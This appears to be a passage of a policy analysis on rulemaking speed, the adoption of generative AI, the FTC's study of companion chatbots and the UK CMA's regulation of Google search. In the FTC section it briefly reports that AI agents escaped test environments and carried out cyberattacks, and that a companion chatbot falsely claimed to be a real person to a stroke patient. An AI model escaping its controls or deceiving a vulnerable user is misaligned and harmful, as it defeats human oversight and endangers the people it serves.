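Congress often sets a deadline for an agency to finish a rule. Jacob Gersen and O'Connell found that rules with deadlines tended to move faster, while rules pending when control of the White House or Congress changed took longer. But officials told GAO that agencies may put other rules aside when Congress gives them a new order, so some of the time saved on one rule may be lost on another.

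Agencies also miss deadlines. The US Fish and Wildlife Service normally has one year to finalise or withdraw certain proposals to protect endangered species. Yackee and Yackee found that it completed slightly less than 60% of its endangered species rules within a year and about 85% within two. It completed nearly all its other rules within one year. Their data include species rules that had no deadline, so the exact number of missed deadlines is unclear. They suggested that missing a deadline might have few consequences for the agency.

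The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required financial regulators to write hundreds of rules, many by fixed dates. The Cato Institute counted 26 major Dodd-Frank rules completed by the end of 2012 and took this as proof that agencies can work quickly when the president wants them to. But the count doesn't show how many other rules were overdue, and it is weak evidence of the quality of the finished ones. Cato itself warned that agencies analyse a rule less carefully when they hurry.

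Agencies appear to do better against their own targets, but they can revise those targets twice a year. In the Cato sample, The Regulatory Review found a median gap of ten days between the publication date listed in the agenda and the actual one. A rule published that close to its latest target may still be years behind its original schedule.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Recent counts mostly measure how many rules agencies are working on, not how long each one takes. The July 2026 agenda lists 2,518 active rules and other actions, including 1,437 at the proposal stage and 985 at the final stage, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2026) at George Washington University. Another 808 are "long-term" actions, on which agencies expect no formal step for at least a year. Many of the active entries would loosen or repeal existing rules, and an agency normally has to propose a repeal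 and take comments on it, as it does for a new rule.

According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, the White House reviewed 449 rules in 2025, 98 of them economically significant, and reviews typically take about two and a half months.

*Regulatory Velocity*, a recent, unsigned web tool from frtracker.app that is still in beta, matches 100 recent final rules to their proposals. The mean time from proposal to final rule was 206 days, and the median was 168. These times are shorter than any agency average in O'Connell's data, but they are weak evidence that agencies have sped up, because the sample is small, covers only finished rules, and excludes the time before the proposal.

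## How fast digital technologies have spread

About 62% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in May 2026, three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share had risen by ten percentage points in a year, about as long as an ordinary market study takes. Neither the personal computer nor the internet had as many users at the same age. User counts don't measure how much people rely on a technology, and researchers disagree about how much this limitation matters.

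### The logistic curve

Researchers often describe the spread of a technology with the logistic curve, a simple formula for an S shape:

p(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here p(t) is the adoption rate at time t. K is the ceiling, the highest share that will ever use the technology. The midpoint t0 is the date when adoption reaches half of K, r sets how steep the curve is, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Adoption grows fastest at the midpoint, at a rate of r × K / 4 a year.

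The easiest way to find r is from the odds, the ratio of users to people who might still become users. On a logistic curve, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by r every year. If K is 100% of adults and use rises from 45% to 55% in a year, the odds go from 45/55, or 0.82, to 55/45, or 1.22. The second number is 1.49 times the first, and the natural logarithm of 1.49 is 0.40, so r is about 0.4 a year.

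Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, report that 44.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024 and 54.5% in August 2025. They have repeated the survey every quarter since August 2024, so a curve drawn through the two August figures can be tested against the other surveys. The public database dates each survey to the first day of its quarter, so the August 2024 figure appears under 1 July.

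| Survey | Measured use | Curve with K = 100%, r = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 44.6% (used to fit) |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| February 2025 | 48.0% | 49.6% |
| May 2025 | 51.9% | 52.1% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 54.5% (used to fit) |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| February 2026 | 57.9% | 59.4% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 61.8% |

The curve matches the newest figure to the decimal, but this is partly luck, since it was more than a point too high for each of the two previous surveys. Each survey had about 5,000 people, so chance alone can shift a result by that much. A straight line through the same two August figures gives 62.0% for May 2026, which is just as good. A logistic curve is almost straight near its midpoint, so these surveys can't show whether adoption is following an S-curve.

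These figures can't show where adoption will stop, either. If K is 80%, the same two August figures give 60.9% for May 2026, less than a point off. By August 2030, however, the curve with the higher ceiling reaches 90% of adults and the one with the lower ceiling reaches 77%. Adoption may already be near a ceiling among people who work in the information sector, such as software and publishing. Bick and colleagues found that 69% of them used generative AI for work in August 2025 and 68% in February 2026, though the figures for this small group fluctuate.

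The curve is also badly wrong when extended backwards. It implies that 29% of adults already used generative AI in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, but the true share must have been close to zero. Use therefore grew by about 25 percentage points a year until August 2024 and by about ten a year after that. An r of 0.4 is reasonable for a forecast one or two years ahead, but it is not much use for predicting the first years of the next technology.

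### Generative AI, the personal computer and the internet

The best-known comparison with earlier technologies comes from the same economists' working paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). Since 1984 the US government has occasionally added questions about computers to its monthly employment survey, and from 2001 about the internet too. Bick, Blandin and Deming copied the wording as closely as they could, changing "Do you use a computer for your job?" to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Before the question, they gave a short definition that named ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. They asked separately about use outside work, and counted anyone who said yes to either question as a user.

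The researchers combined surveys from August and November 2024, with more than 10,000 respondents aged 18 to 64. A commercial company recruited them online, so they were not a random sample of Americans. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, employment and other characteristics. They also put their questions into a different online survey in December 2024, where the overall rate was 40.7%, compared with 39.6% in their own surveys.

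People who join online panels might like technology more than others do. To check this, the researchers compared their results with a Pew survey that had recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT, and the researchers found 29%. The similar figures are reassuring, but Pew asked in February 2024, at least six months earlier, when fewer people would have tried it.

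Technologies of different ages can be compared by counting years from each one's mass-market launch: the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022. About 20% of adults used a PC after three years, and about 20% used the internet after two. Nearly 40% used generative AI after two years.

Generative AI's lead over computers came almost entirely from use outside work. In the original estimates, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25% who used a computer for theirs in 1984. Outside work, the shares were 34% for generative AI and 5% for computers.

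The starting dates make the older technologies look slightly faster to spread, at least for computers. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Counting from then, the PC took seven years to reach 20%, which widens the gap with generative AI.

Bick and colleagues have revised their estimates for 2024. In September 2024 they reported that 39% of adults had used generative AI that August, and a June 2025 draft still gave nearly 40% for late 2024. In October 2025 they raised the figure to 45%, which the 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* kept. The share of workers who had used it for work in the previous week rose from 23% to 27%, and the upper estimate of the share of work hours in which people used it rose from 5% to 7%. Estimated time savings stayed at 1.4% of work hours.

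The researchers had finished these interviews in 2024, so the increase comes from a change in how they processed the answers, not in what people did. It equals about six months of growth at the recent pace. It also changed their conclusion about adoption at work, which they still described in October 2025 as being as fast as the PC's but call faster in the journal. The larger claim, that overall use spread faster than either older technology, holds with both sets of numbers.

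### The latest readings

The newest US figures range from 13% to 78%.

| Who is counted | What counts as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 | Any use of generative AI | May 2026 | 62% |
| Employed adults aged 18 to 64 | Any use of generative AI for work | May 2026 | 45% |
| Employees, Gallup poll | Any use of AI at work | February 2026 | 50% |
| Employees, Gallup poll | Daily use of AI at work | February 2026 | 13% |
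| Firms, Census Bureau survey | Any use of AI in the business | March 2026 | 17% |
| Workers, by employer | Employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |

The second row comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), which puts the same share at 33% in August 2024. Gallup interviewed 23,717 employees and found that use at work had risen from 21% in mid-2023, according to *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (Tech Newsday, 2026). *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) compares three recent surveys of use at work, one of which found a decrease.

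The last two rows can both be right because they weight firms differently. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, while the 78% figure weights each firm by its number of employees, including those who don't use AI. Allen (2026) points out in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, that 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees and employ only about 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees are the heaviest users of AI, and they make up less than 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers.

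Other surveys of firms give much higher numbers. The consulting company McKinsey reported in late 2025 that 88% of organisations used AI. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, attribute much of the gap between this and the Census figure to McKinsey's sample, which was not random and included many large corporations.

The wording of the Census question also changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and the rate rose from about 6% to about 10% in the twelve months to September 2025. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and by the end of the year the rate was 18%. Much of that jump came from the new question. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Europe, where firms answer both kinds of question, five times as many use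 AI for some purpose as use it in production.

In a survey of workers in seven countries in early 2026, 43% of those in the US used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% across the six European countries. The European rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the UK. Workers were more likely to use it if their employer encouraged it. Differences in encouragement and in the mix of jobs and firms statistically accounted for nearly all of the gap between the US and Europe.

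Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, puts generative AI at 53% "population-level adoption" within three years. This widely quoted figure is easy to mistake for a global one, but it covers only the US. According to a footnote, the data are the same surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64, pooled by year. The 53% is the rounded average of the four 2025 surveys, 52.6%. The same chapter gives Microsoft's estimates by country for the second half of 2025, which put the US in 24th place at 28.3% and Singapore at 61%, with much lower rates in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The two US figures come from different methods.

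### The internet, smartphones and social media

The table shows the adoption of five technologies in the US. I calculated r in the same way as for generative AI above, assuming a ceiling of 100%.

| Technology | Earlier reading | Later reading | r per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer (use) | 20% in 1984 | 70% in 2003 | 0.12 |
| Internet (use) | 20% in 1997 | 60% in 2002 | 0.36 |
| Social media (use) | 5% in 2005 | 50% in 2011 | 0.49 |
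| Smartphone (ownership) | 35% in 2011 | 81% in 2019 | 0.26 |
| Generative AI (use) | 45% in August 2024 | 62% in May 2026 | 0.40 |

The computer and internet figures come from the working paper by Bick, Blandin and Deming, and the smartphone and social media figures come from Pew's surveys of American adults. The figures don't all cover the same ages, and some measure owning a device while others measure using a service, so small differences in r mean little.

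Growth slowed sharply in the later years of each curve. Internet use took nearly two decades to rise from 60% to about 90%. Social media use rose 45 percentage points between 2005 and 2011 but only 22 over the next ten years, reaching 72% in 2021. A forecast that extended the early social media curve toward a ceiling of 100% would have predicted nearly universal use by then.

### Do technologies spread faster now?

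In the table, social media's early rise was steeper than generative AI's, and the internet's was nearly as steep. At the internet's pace between 1997 and 2002, going from 45% to 55% of adults would have taken about 13 months, compared with 12 for generative AI. The technologies differed much more in how soon they reached 45%. Generative AI took 21 months from its first mass-market product, while the internet took about five years and the PC about 13 years, based on the fitted curves.

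Economists who study longer periods do find a trend towards faster adoption. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over nearly two centuries. Countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, but they adopted newer technologies sooner. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get a technology but falling further behind in how intensively they use it, so a technology can arrive early and still be little used for decades.

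Generative AI was also cheaper to start using than the PC or the internet. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, Deming described it as built on top of those two technologies. A family in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, and in 1996 it needed a modem and a subscription. In 2022 most people could open a free website on a device they already owned. This fits the finding that generative AI's lead over the PC was so large outside work, where people had to pay for their own computers. Cost cannot be the whole explanation, though, because it doesn't explain why people kept using these tools. Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that nearly 90% of users use them every week.

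Generative AI spread through phones and networks that people already had, so comparing its adoption with the PC's exaggerates how much more people wanted it. This makes little difference to a regulator, since the users are there either way. The next piece of software will also be able to use those phones and networks, so the PC is a poor guide to how much time a government will have to study it. Technologies that need new physical equipment, such as robots, may still spread at closer to the PC's speed.

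### Shallow and deep adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that user counts are misleading. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of a method from the development of products, their adoption by individuals, and the slower changes in organisations and laws needed to make full use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until owners had rebuilt them and reorganised the work, which took decades. They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

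They also criticise the comparison with the PC because it ignores the price of a computer and how many hours people used one. They point out that 40% of adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The surveys have since collected more data on hours, daily use and particular tasks, so the argument can be tested against 2026 data.

Narayanan and Kapoor are still largely right about the level of use. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in a given week in the second quarter of 2026, but that it was used in only 6.3% of all work hours. Workers estimated that it saved them 2.2% of their hours, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. However, the FRED series now gives 4.1% of work hours for the third quarter of 2024, which is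 above the range that Narayanan and Kapoor quoted.

Hours of use haven't been falling further behind the number of users. Between those two dates, the share of weekly users rose by 39% and the share of assisted hours by 54%. Roughly three-quarters of the extra hours came from new users and the rest from people using it more. Allen reports that 12% of workers used generative AI every day in November 2025, up by about a third in a year, and total use at work rose by about the same proportion.

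Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call generative AI adoption "widespread but shallow" in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* Between August 2025 and May 2026, they asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those they used generative AI for. More than 20% of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but the share of workers using it did not exceed 70% for any task. The share exceeded 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks, according to the researchers' summary, Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

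Some of the lowest rates are in occupations where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect them. Only 10% of licensed practical nurses used generative AI at work. Among medical secretaries, 17% did, although a common measure of how much of a job AI could do had predicted 61%. The researchers suggest privacy rules and the seriousness of errors as likely reasons. But 85% of information security analysts used it, and their mistakes can also have serious consequences. Responsibility for such consequences does not seem to be enough to keep people from using AI, at least when they work on a computer and have some freedom in how they do their work.

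In the same study, people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. This suggests that people learn to apply it more widely, so use may deepen over time, but it may also be that the keenest people started first. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's survey of executives, firms expected little growth in the number of adopters over the next three years, with a net 4% moving from no AI to some. If they are right, most further change in those firms would come from heavier use.

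Surveys can also understate deep use because people don't notice some of the AI they use, such as a summary at the top of a search page. "Hours assisted" measures the worker's time, so an AI agent, a system that carries out a long task by itself, might do a day's work after a five-minute instruction and add only five minutes to the total. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, few firms had gone beyond trials with agents, though 24% of technology companies were using them at scale in software engineering. As agents spread, hours will become a worse measure of how much work AI is doing.

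A person can get bad medical advice from a chatbot in a single conversation, so the number of users is a good enough measure for rules that protect consumers, including teenagers who use companion chatbots. For rules on AI in hospital treatment or hiring, the share of decisions that involve AI would be a better measure than the share of firms that use it. The surveys do not measure the share of decisions directly, but the rates for nurses and medical secretaries suggest that parts of health care were still at an early stage of adopting AI in mid-2026.

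## The US Federal Trade Commission's studies of social media and AI chatbots

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Miller and Swift in June 2026 that the agency usually takes about five years to complete a 6(b) study. But based on published dates, six finished studies took between one year and a little over five, with a median of about two and a half. Ferguson expects to publish the agency's study of companion chatbots in 2027. It had not appeared by early December 2026, by which time at least 16 states had chatbot laws and the FTC had opened a separate investigation of AI companies.

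### How a 6(b) study runs

A study begins when the commissioners vote to authorise compulsory orders. They voted 3–0 for the chatbot study, which the FTC announced on 11 September 2025. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters. The FTC wanted to know how these companies test their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, what they do to limit it, and how they make money from user engagement.

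The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) contains 23 numbered requests, many with a dozen parts, and most cover the period since January 2022. Each company had 45 days to answer, and 14 days to tell FTC staff which questions it could not answer from its own records. Companies had to give monthly user numbers for each age group, list the 100 most popular characters of each year, and explain any decision to reject a safeguard. A company official had to swear to the answers.

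Staff then negotiate the scope of the orders with the companies. They told the companies to call as soon as possible and to suggest a narrower version of any request that covered more than the agency needed. A company can also petition the Commission to cancel or limit the order. If a company doesn't answer, the FTC can go to federal court, according to the US government's note in the OECD's *Methodologies for Conducting Market Studies* (2017).

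The 45 days ran out around the end of October 2025. In June 2026 Ferguson said the companies were cooperating and that data was "already arriving", which suggests that the FTC was still collecting answers about eight months after the deadline.

Next, staff have to make the answers comparable. Each chatbot company reports how many chat sessions its users have and its own definition of a session, so one company might count three sessions where another would count one. In an earlier study of patent firms, the FTC reduced this problem by asking for short spreadsheet entries such as dates and yes-or-no answers. Staff also have to protect trade secrets, so they publish confidential information only in aggregate or anonymous form. That may be difficult with seven companies, two of them under the same owner, because readers could easily guess which company a distinctive figure belongs to.

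### The ten-company rule

If the FTC wants to question ten or more companies, federal paperwork law normally requires the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to approve the questions. The FTC has to ask for public comments twice before it can get that approval.

The agency went through this to study whether the merger remedies it set between 2006 and 2012 had worked. The FTC often allows a merger that would otherwise harm competition if the companies agree to remedies, such as selling part of the business or accepting other limits.

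| Step | Date | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| FTC announces the proposed study | 9 January 2015 | 0 |
| First notice asks for comments | 16 January 2015 | 0 |
| Second notice asks for comments | 16 June 2015 | 5 |
| OMB approves the questions | 12 August 2015 | 7 |
| FTC releases the report | 3 February 2017 | 25 |

Clearance therefore took seven of the 25 months. The first notice drew four comments. In the second notice (Federal Register, 2015), the FTC planned to send orders to about 250 firms and expected each to need ten hours to respond. The agency did improve its plan in the meantime, for example by correcting the number of buyers that had acquired businesses under these orders from 47 to 56, but staff found this error in their own review.

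Public comments were more useful in the patent study. The FTC had drafted a demand for all documents relating to a firm's acquisitions, but after objections it asked only for the agreements and for reports written for senior people or outsiders. The two notices were more than seven months apart in that study, and 13 months apart in a study of generic drugs.

Since 2020 the FTC has often kept its studies below the paperwork rule's threshold. It questioned five technology companies about their past acquisitions and nine about social media and video streaming. In 2023 it began studies of eight platforms and five credit-reporting agencies, according to LexBlog. Ferguson said that his staff had picked the chatbot companies "very selectively" because he didn't want the study "to last forever". He did not mention the paperwork rule, but choosing seven companies probably saved at least half a year.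 That choice also left out smaller companies, such as the one behind Replika, a well-known companion app.

### Testing the five-year figure

The table lists nine 6(b) studies with known opening dates, but it is not complete. Durations run from the first public notice or, where there was none, from the announcement of the orders.

| Study | Needed clearance | Opened | Report | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
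| Authorized generic drugs | Yes | April 2006 | August 2011 | 64 |
| Patent assertion firms | Yes | October 2013 | October 2016 | 36 |
| Merger remedies | Yes | January 2015 | February 2017 | 25 |
| Acquisitions by large technology firms | No | February 2020 | September 2021 | 19 |
| Social media and video streaming | No | December 2020 | September 2024 | 45 |
| Drug benefit managers | No | June 2022 | Interim only | Over 41 |
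| AI partnerships | No | January 2024 | January 2025 | 12 |
| Surveillance pricing | No | July 2024 | None by January 2026 | Over 18 |
| Companion chatbots | No | September 2025 | None by December 2026 | Over 15 |

The six finished studies took just under three years on average. Only the study of authorized generics, which are generic versions sold under the brand-name drug's approval, took five years.

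The three unfinished studies will raise that average, but probably not to five years, because they would each have to last more than nine years for all nine studies to average that long. The median can't rise above 45 months, however long they take. Ferguson may have been including preparation before the public opening, or older studies that are not in the table, but his figure is too high for the FTC's recent studies of technology companies.

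Studies that avoid clearance can still take years. The social media study covered only nine services, but the agency took almost four years to release its findings (ZwillGen, *FTC Releases Findings From Investigation of Social Media & Streaming Companies*, 2024). By then Twitter, one of the nine, had a new owner and a new name. The FTC (2025) finished its report on the partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers much faster, but that study dealt with a handful of deals rather than millions of users.

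In its surveillance pricing study, the FTC is examining companies that help sellers use personal data to set individual prices. Staff published early findings in January 2025, but a year later the FTC still listed only the orders among its reports. Critics may attack interim findings as unfinished work. CEI's *FTC Flunks Interim Report* describes objections to both the content of the FTC's 2024 interim report on pharmacy benefit managers and how the agency produced it.

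If the chatbot report comes out in 2027, the study will have taken between 16 and 27 months. Three of the six finished studies took 27 months or less, so Ferguson's forecast is reasonable but far from certain. The social media study is probably the best comparison, since it also dealt with consumer products and large amounts of user data. If the chatbot study takes as long, its report will appear in June 2029.

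### Most teenagers were already using chatbots

About 64% of American teenagers used chatbots in 2025, the year the FTC opened its study, and 28% used them almost daily. These Pew figures are cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology. Both the figures and the FTC's study cover chatbots in general. The FTC's order defines a companion product as a generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering advice or entertainment, which includes ChatGPT. JCOTS also sees little point in separate rules for companion apps, because people turn to general chatbots for emotional support too.

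*US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens* (Pedro, 2026) reports that a newer survey by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found that 67% of children aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots. That doesn't mean use has grown by three points, because the newer survey includes younger children and counts anyone who has ever tried a chatbot.

Intimate uses are less common but still widespread. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*. Aura, which sells a parental monitoring app, examined how 10,000 users aged 13 to 17 used AI companions over six months. The main use was sexual or romantic role-play for 36%, homework for 13% and emotional support for 11%, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Teenagers whose parents install monitoring software may not be typical, and Aura benefits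 financially if parents worry.

Most teenagers who would ever use a chatbot had therefore probably started before the FTC sent its first order. A shorter study couldn't have changed that, but it might have affected what they encountered while the agency was working.

The products were changing too. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for younger users. Common Sense Media tested it and found most of the safeguards failed (Chatterjee, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*). The FTC's questions cover the period up to the day a company finishes answering. If OpenAI finished before August, its answers may describe the new protections only as plans, or not at all.

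### What happened before any report

State officials acted before the FTC opened its study. Texas began investigating Character.AI in December 2024, and 44 attorneys general sent AI companies a warning letter about child safety in August 2025, according to PPC Land.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026, less than four months after the FTC announced its study, and allows individuals to sue. New York and Connecticut also have laws on companion chatbots (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). JCOTS counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026, and 16 states had passed laws by the end of July. They did so despite a White House order that discouraged burdensome state AI laws but made an exception for child safety. In April 2026, a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots,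 but its members expected it to be hard to pass.

By June 2026, families had filed at least 20 wrongful-death cases against AI companies. Character.AI settled several lawsuits early that year, filed for bankruptcy in October, and then tried to sell its users' chat histories. State attorneys general say the histories come from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale, and the auction was due on 1 December.

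The FTC had asked Character Technologies more than a year earlier which data it kept, for how long, and who could buy it. The agency may have answers that would help the bankruptcy court, but they were not public while the court was deciding what to do with the data. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models and whether the company had a right to the data.

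In February 2026 Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) asked the FTC to broaden its study to include the risks to older adults. They cited the case of a man who had suffered a stroke and whose AI companion repeatedly told him that it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet. The order puts everyone aged 25 or over in a single age group, so the FTC would need new data to distinguish 70-year-old users from 30-year-old users. Collecting it would probably delay the report.

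The FTC also acted before its own report was out. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about alleged political bias in chatbots' answers. On 30 September it confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The FTC was preparing to request documents and testimony from executives, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026). The agency does not usually compel testimony in 6(b) studies.

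The FTC's chatbot study shows that the agency can start investigating a new risk within months when it doesn't have to study the whole industry first. The study covers seven companies, not including Anthropic, and the risks chatbots pose to lonely teenagers are a different problem from AI agents escaping human control.

### Should regulators study first?

Ferguson wants to understand the industry before he sues companies in it. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," he said in June. He plans to rely on existing law against deception and unfair practices, and he needs to know what consumers expect from a chatbot before he can judge whether a company's claim is false. He also hopes the report will give legislators better evidence than anecdotes and a few high-profile cases.

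The patent study shows what compulsory data can add. The FTC questioned 22 firms that buy patents and demand payment from alleged infringers. Four of them had signed only 9% of the licences but earned 80% of the revenue. These four negotiated licences for large collections of patents, while the others typically sued first and settled for small sums. Staff had not expected this split, and outsiders couldn't have found it because most of the deals were confidential. Chatbot harms might also be concentrated, for instance among the heaviest users. The FTC asked for minutes of use at the 95th percentile as well as the median, so its staff should be able to compare heavy use with typical use.

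Other people worry about hasty laws. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) mainly criticizes legislators for copying age checks and bans from social media bills. Ambrose thinks these measures cut children off from useful tools and do little for their safety, but also sees a clear need for effective rules and supports some now, including standards for conversations about suicide.

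JCOTS recommends legislating now, although it concedes that there is little evidence yet that chatbot design causes harm across the whole population. Its reasons are that some users have suffered extreme harm and that companies have not shown enough commitment to safety on their own. JCOTS believes that social media policy came too late partly because governments waited for scientific proof and lacked public data. It therefore wants laws that force companies to disclose information, so that the evidence improves after the rules take effect.

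This argument seems the stronger one when the duties are narrow. A legislature doesn't need to know how many minutes teenagers spend with chatbots before it requires companies to respond safely to a suicidal message. Ferguson's caution makes more sense for a ban on companion chatbots for all minors, which would affect millions of users who may not have been harmed.

The FTC's report may not settle whether chatbots cause harm. The agency asked companies for complaints, internal tests and existing research, but it is not running its own experiments. If the companies never measured whether their chatbots make teenagers lonelier, the report can't establish whether they do. It may also come too late for the next round of laws. Most state legislatures do the bulk of their work in the first half of the year, so a report published in the autumn of 2027 would mainly inform bills in 2028.

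## The UK competition authority and Google search, 2019–2026

The FTC can use its old, general powers against chatbot companies while it studies them. In the UK, the CMA studied Google and Facebook for a year, concluded that its own general powers were too weak, and asked the government for a new law. Google first had to obey a rule under that law in September 2026, 86 months after the CMA opened the study.

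### Seven years, step by step

The CMA opened its market study of online platforms and digital advertising on 3 July 2019, according to SCL's *CMA launches digital markets strategy* (2019). It reported on 1 July 2020, one day before its deadline.

| Step | Date | Months since opening |
|---|---|---|
| CMA opens the study | 3 July 2019 | 0 |
| CMA publishes the final report | 1 July 2020 | 12 |
| Government accepts the findings | 27 November 2020 | 17 |
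| Government introduces the bill | 25 April 2023 | 46 |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act becomes law | 24 May 2024 | 59 |
| CMA opens its first investigation under the Act, into Google search | 14 January 2025 | 66 |
| CMA designates Google | 10 October 2025 | 75 |
| CMA proposes the first rules | 28 January 2026 | 79 |
| CMA imposes the publisher rule | 3 June 2026 | 83 |
| CMA imposes the fair ranking and data portability rules | 17 June 2026 | 83 |
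| Data portability rule applies | 17 September 2026 | 86 |
| Publisher rule applies, except for one part | 3 December 2026 | 89 |

The 83 months up to the first rule fall into four stages.

| Stage | Months | Share of the 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding | 12 | 14% |
| Legislation, including the wait for the Act to start | 54 | 65% |
| Designation | 9 | 11% |
| Rule design | 8 | 10% |

The 83 months end on the day the CMA imposed the publisher rule, but Google had six months to prepare for it. The data portability rule came two weeks later and allowed only three months, so it took effect first. It requires Google to let people pass their search data to other companies, such as reward schemes. Google already offered a tool for this, and the CMA described the rule as putting that voluntary process on a legal footing. Google therefore first had to do something new under the publisher rule,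 at 89 months.

### What the CMA found, and what it asked for

An expert panel led by the economist Jason Furman had recommended the study in March 2019. The CMA's *Online platforms and digital advertising market study* (2020) drew on more than 100 compulsory notices, over 150 meetings and several billion search queries from a single week. Google handled more than 90% of UK searches. For a sample of similar searches, it charged advertisers 30% to 40% more than Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In 2019 it paid around £1.2 billion to be the default search engine on phones and browsers in the UK.

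The CMA concluded that the legal test for opening a market investigation had been met but left the matter to legislation, as the law firm Hausfeld described in *Festina lente (make haste, slowly)*. An investigation would have let the CMA impose remedies itself. The CMA reasoned that it could only tackle individual practices with its existing tools, while the problems were broad and changed quickly. It wanted a mandatory code of conduct for the most powerful platforms and a specialist Digital Markets Unit to enforce it.

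That choice delayed action. A market investigation and its remedies would have had to be finished by May 2023 under the 46-month legal limit, and the government introduced its bill only in April 2023. But a market investigation might have been challenged in court, and remedies designed around the search engine of 2020 would probably have needed rewriting for AI.

The Act follows the CMA's plan closely. The CMA can designate a company as having strategic market status in a particular digital activity if it has substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. Designation allows the CMA to write rules for that company alone, called conduct requirements, after a public consultation. It is not a finding that the company has broken the law. Each rule must be proportionate, belong to a type listed in the Act, and serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and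 transparency, which are almost the same three aims the CMA proposed in 2020.

The CMA had also said in its 2020 report that Google and Facebook would have strategic market status on "any reasonable test". It still needed nine months to designate Google in 2025, because the Act requires a fresh investigation. Some of the investigation repeated earlier work, but the CMA also commissioned research on how people were using AI assistants to search the web, which it could not have studied in 2019.

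### Why the law took so long

The government accepted the findings within five months, so there was little dispute over the evidence. In its *Government response to CMA digital advertising market study* (2020), ministers said that some of the problems needed urgent action and that they would legislate "as soon as parliamentary time allows". They had already asked a CMA-led taskforce for advice on the design and planned to consult the public in 2021.

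Another 29 months passed before the government introduced a bill. It spent some of that time designing the regime. Its response to the consultation, published on 6 May 2022, no longer included a plan to lower the standard of proof for blocking mergers by big technology companies, according to Linklaters' *Has the UK Digital Markets Unit regime become a damp squib*. The government still gave no date for the new powers. The Queen's Speech four days later, which set out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament, promised only a draft bill.

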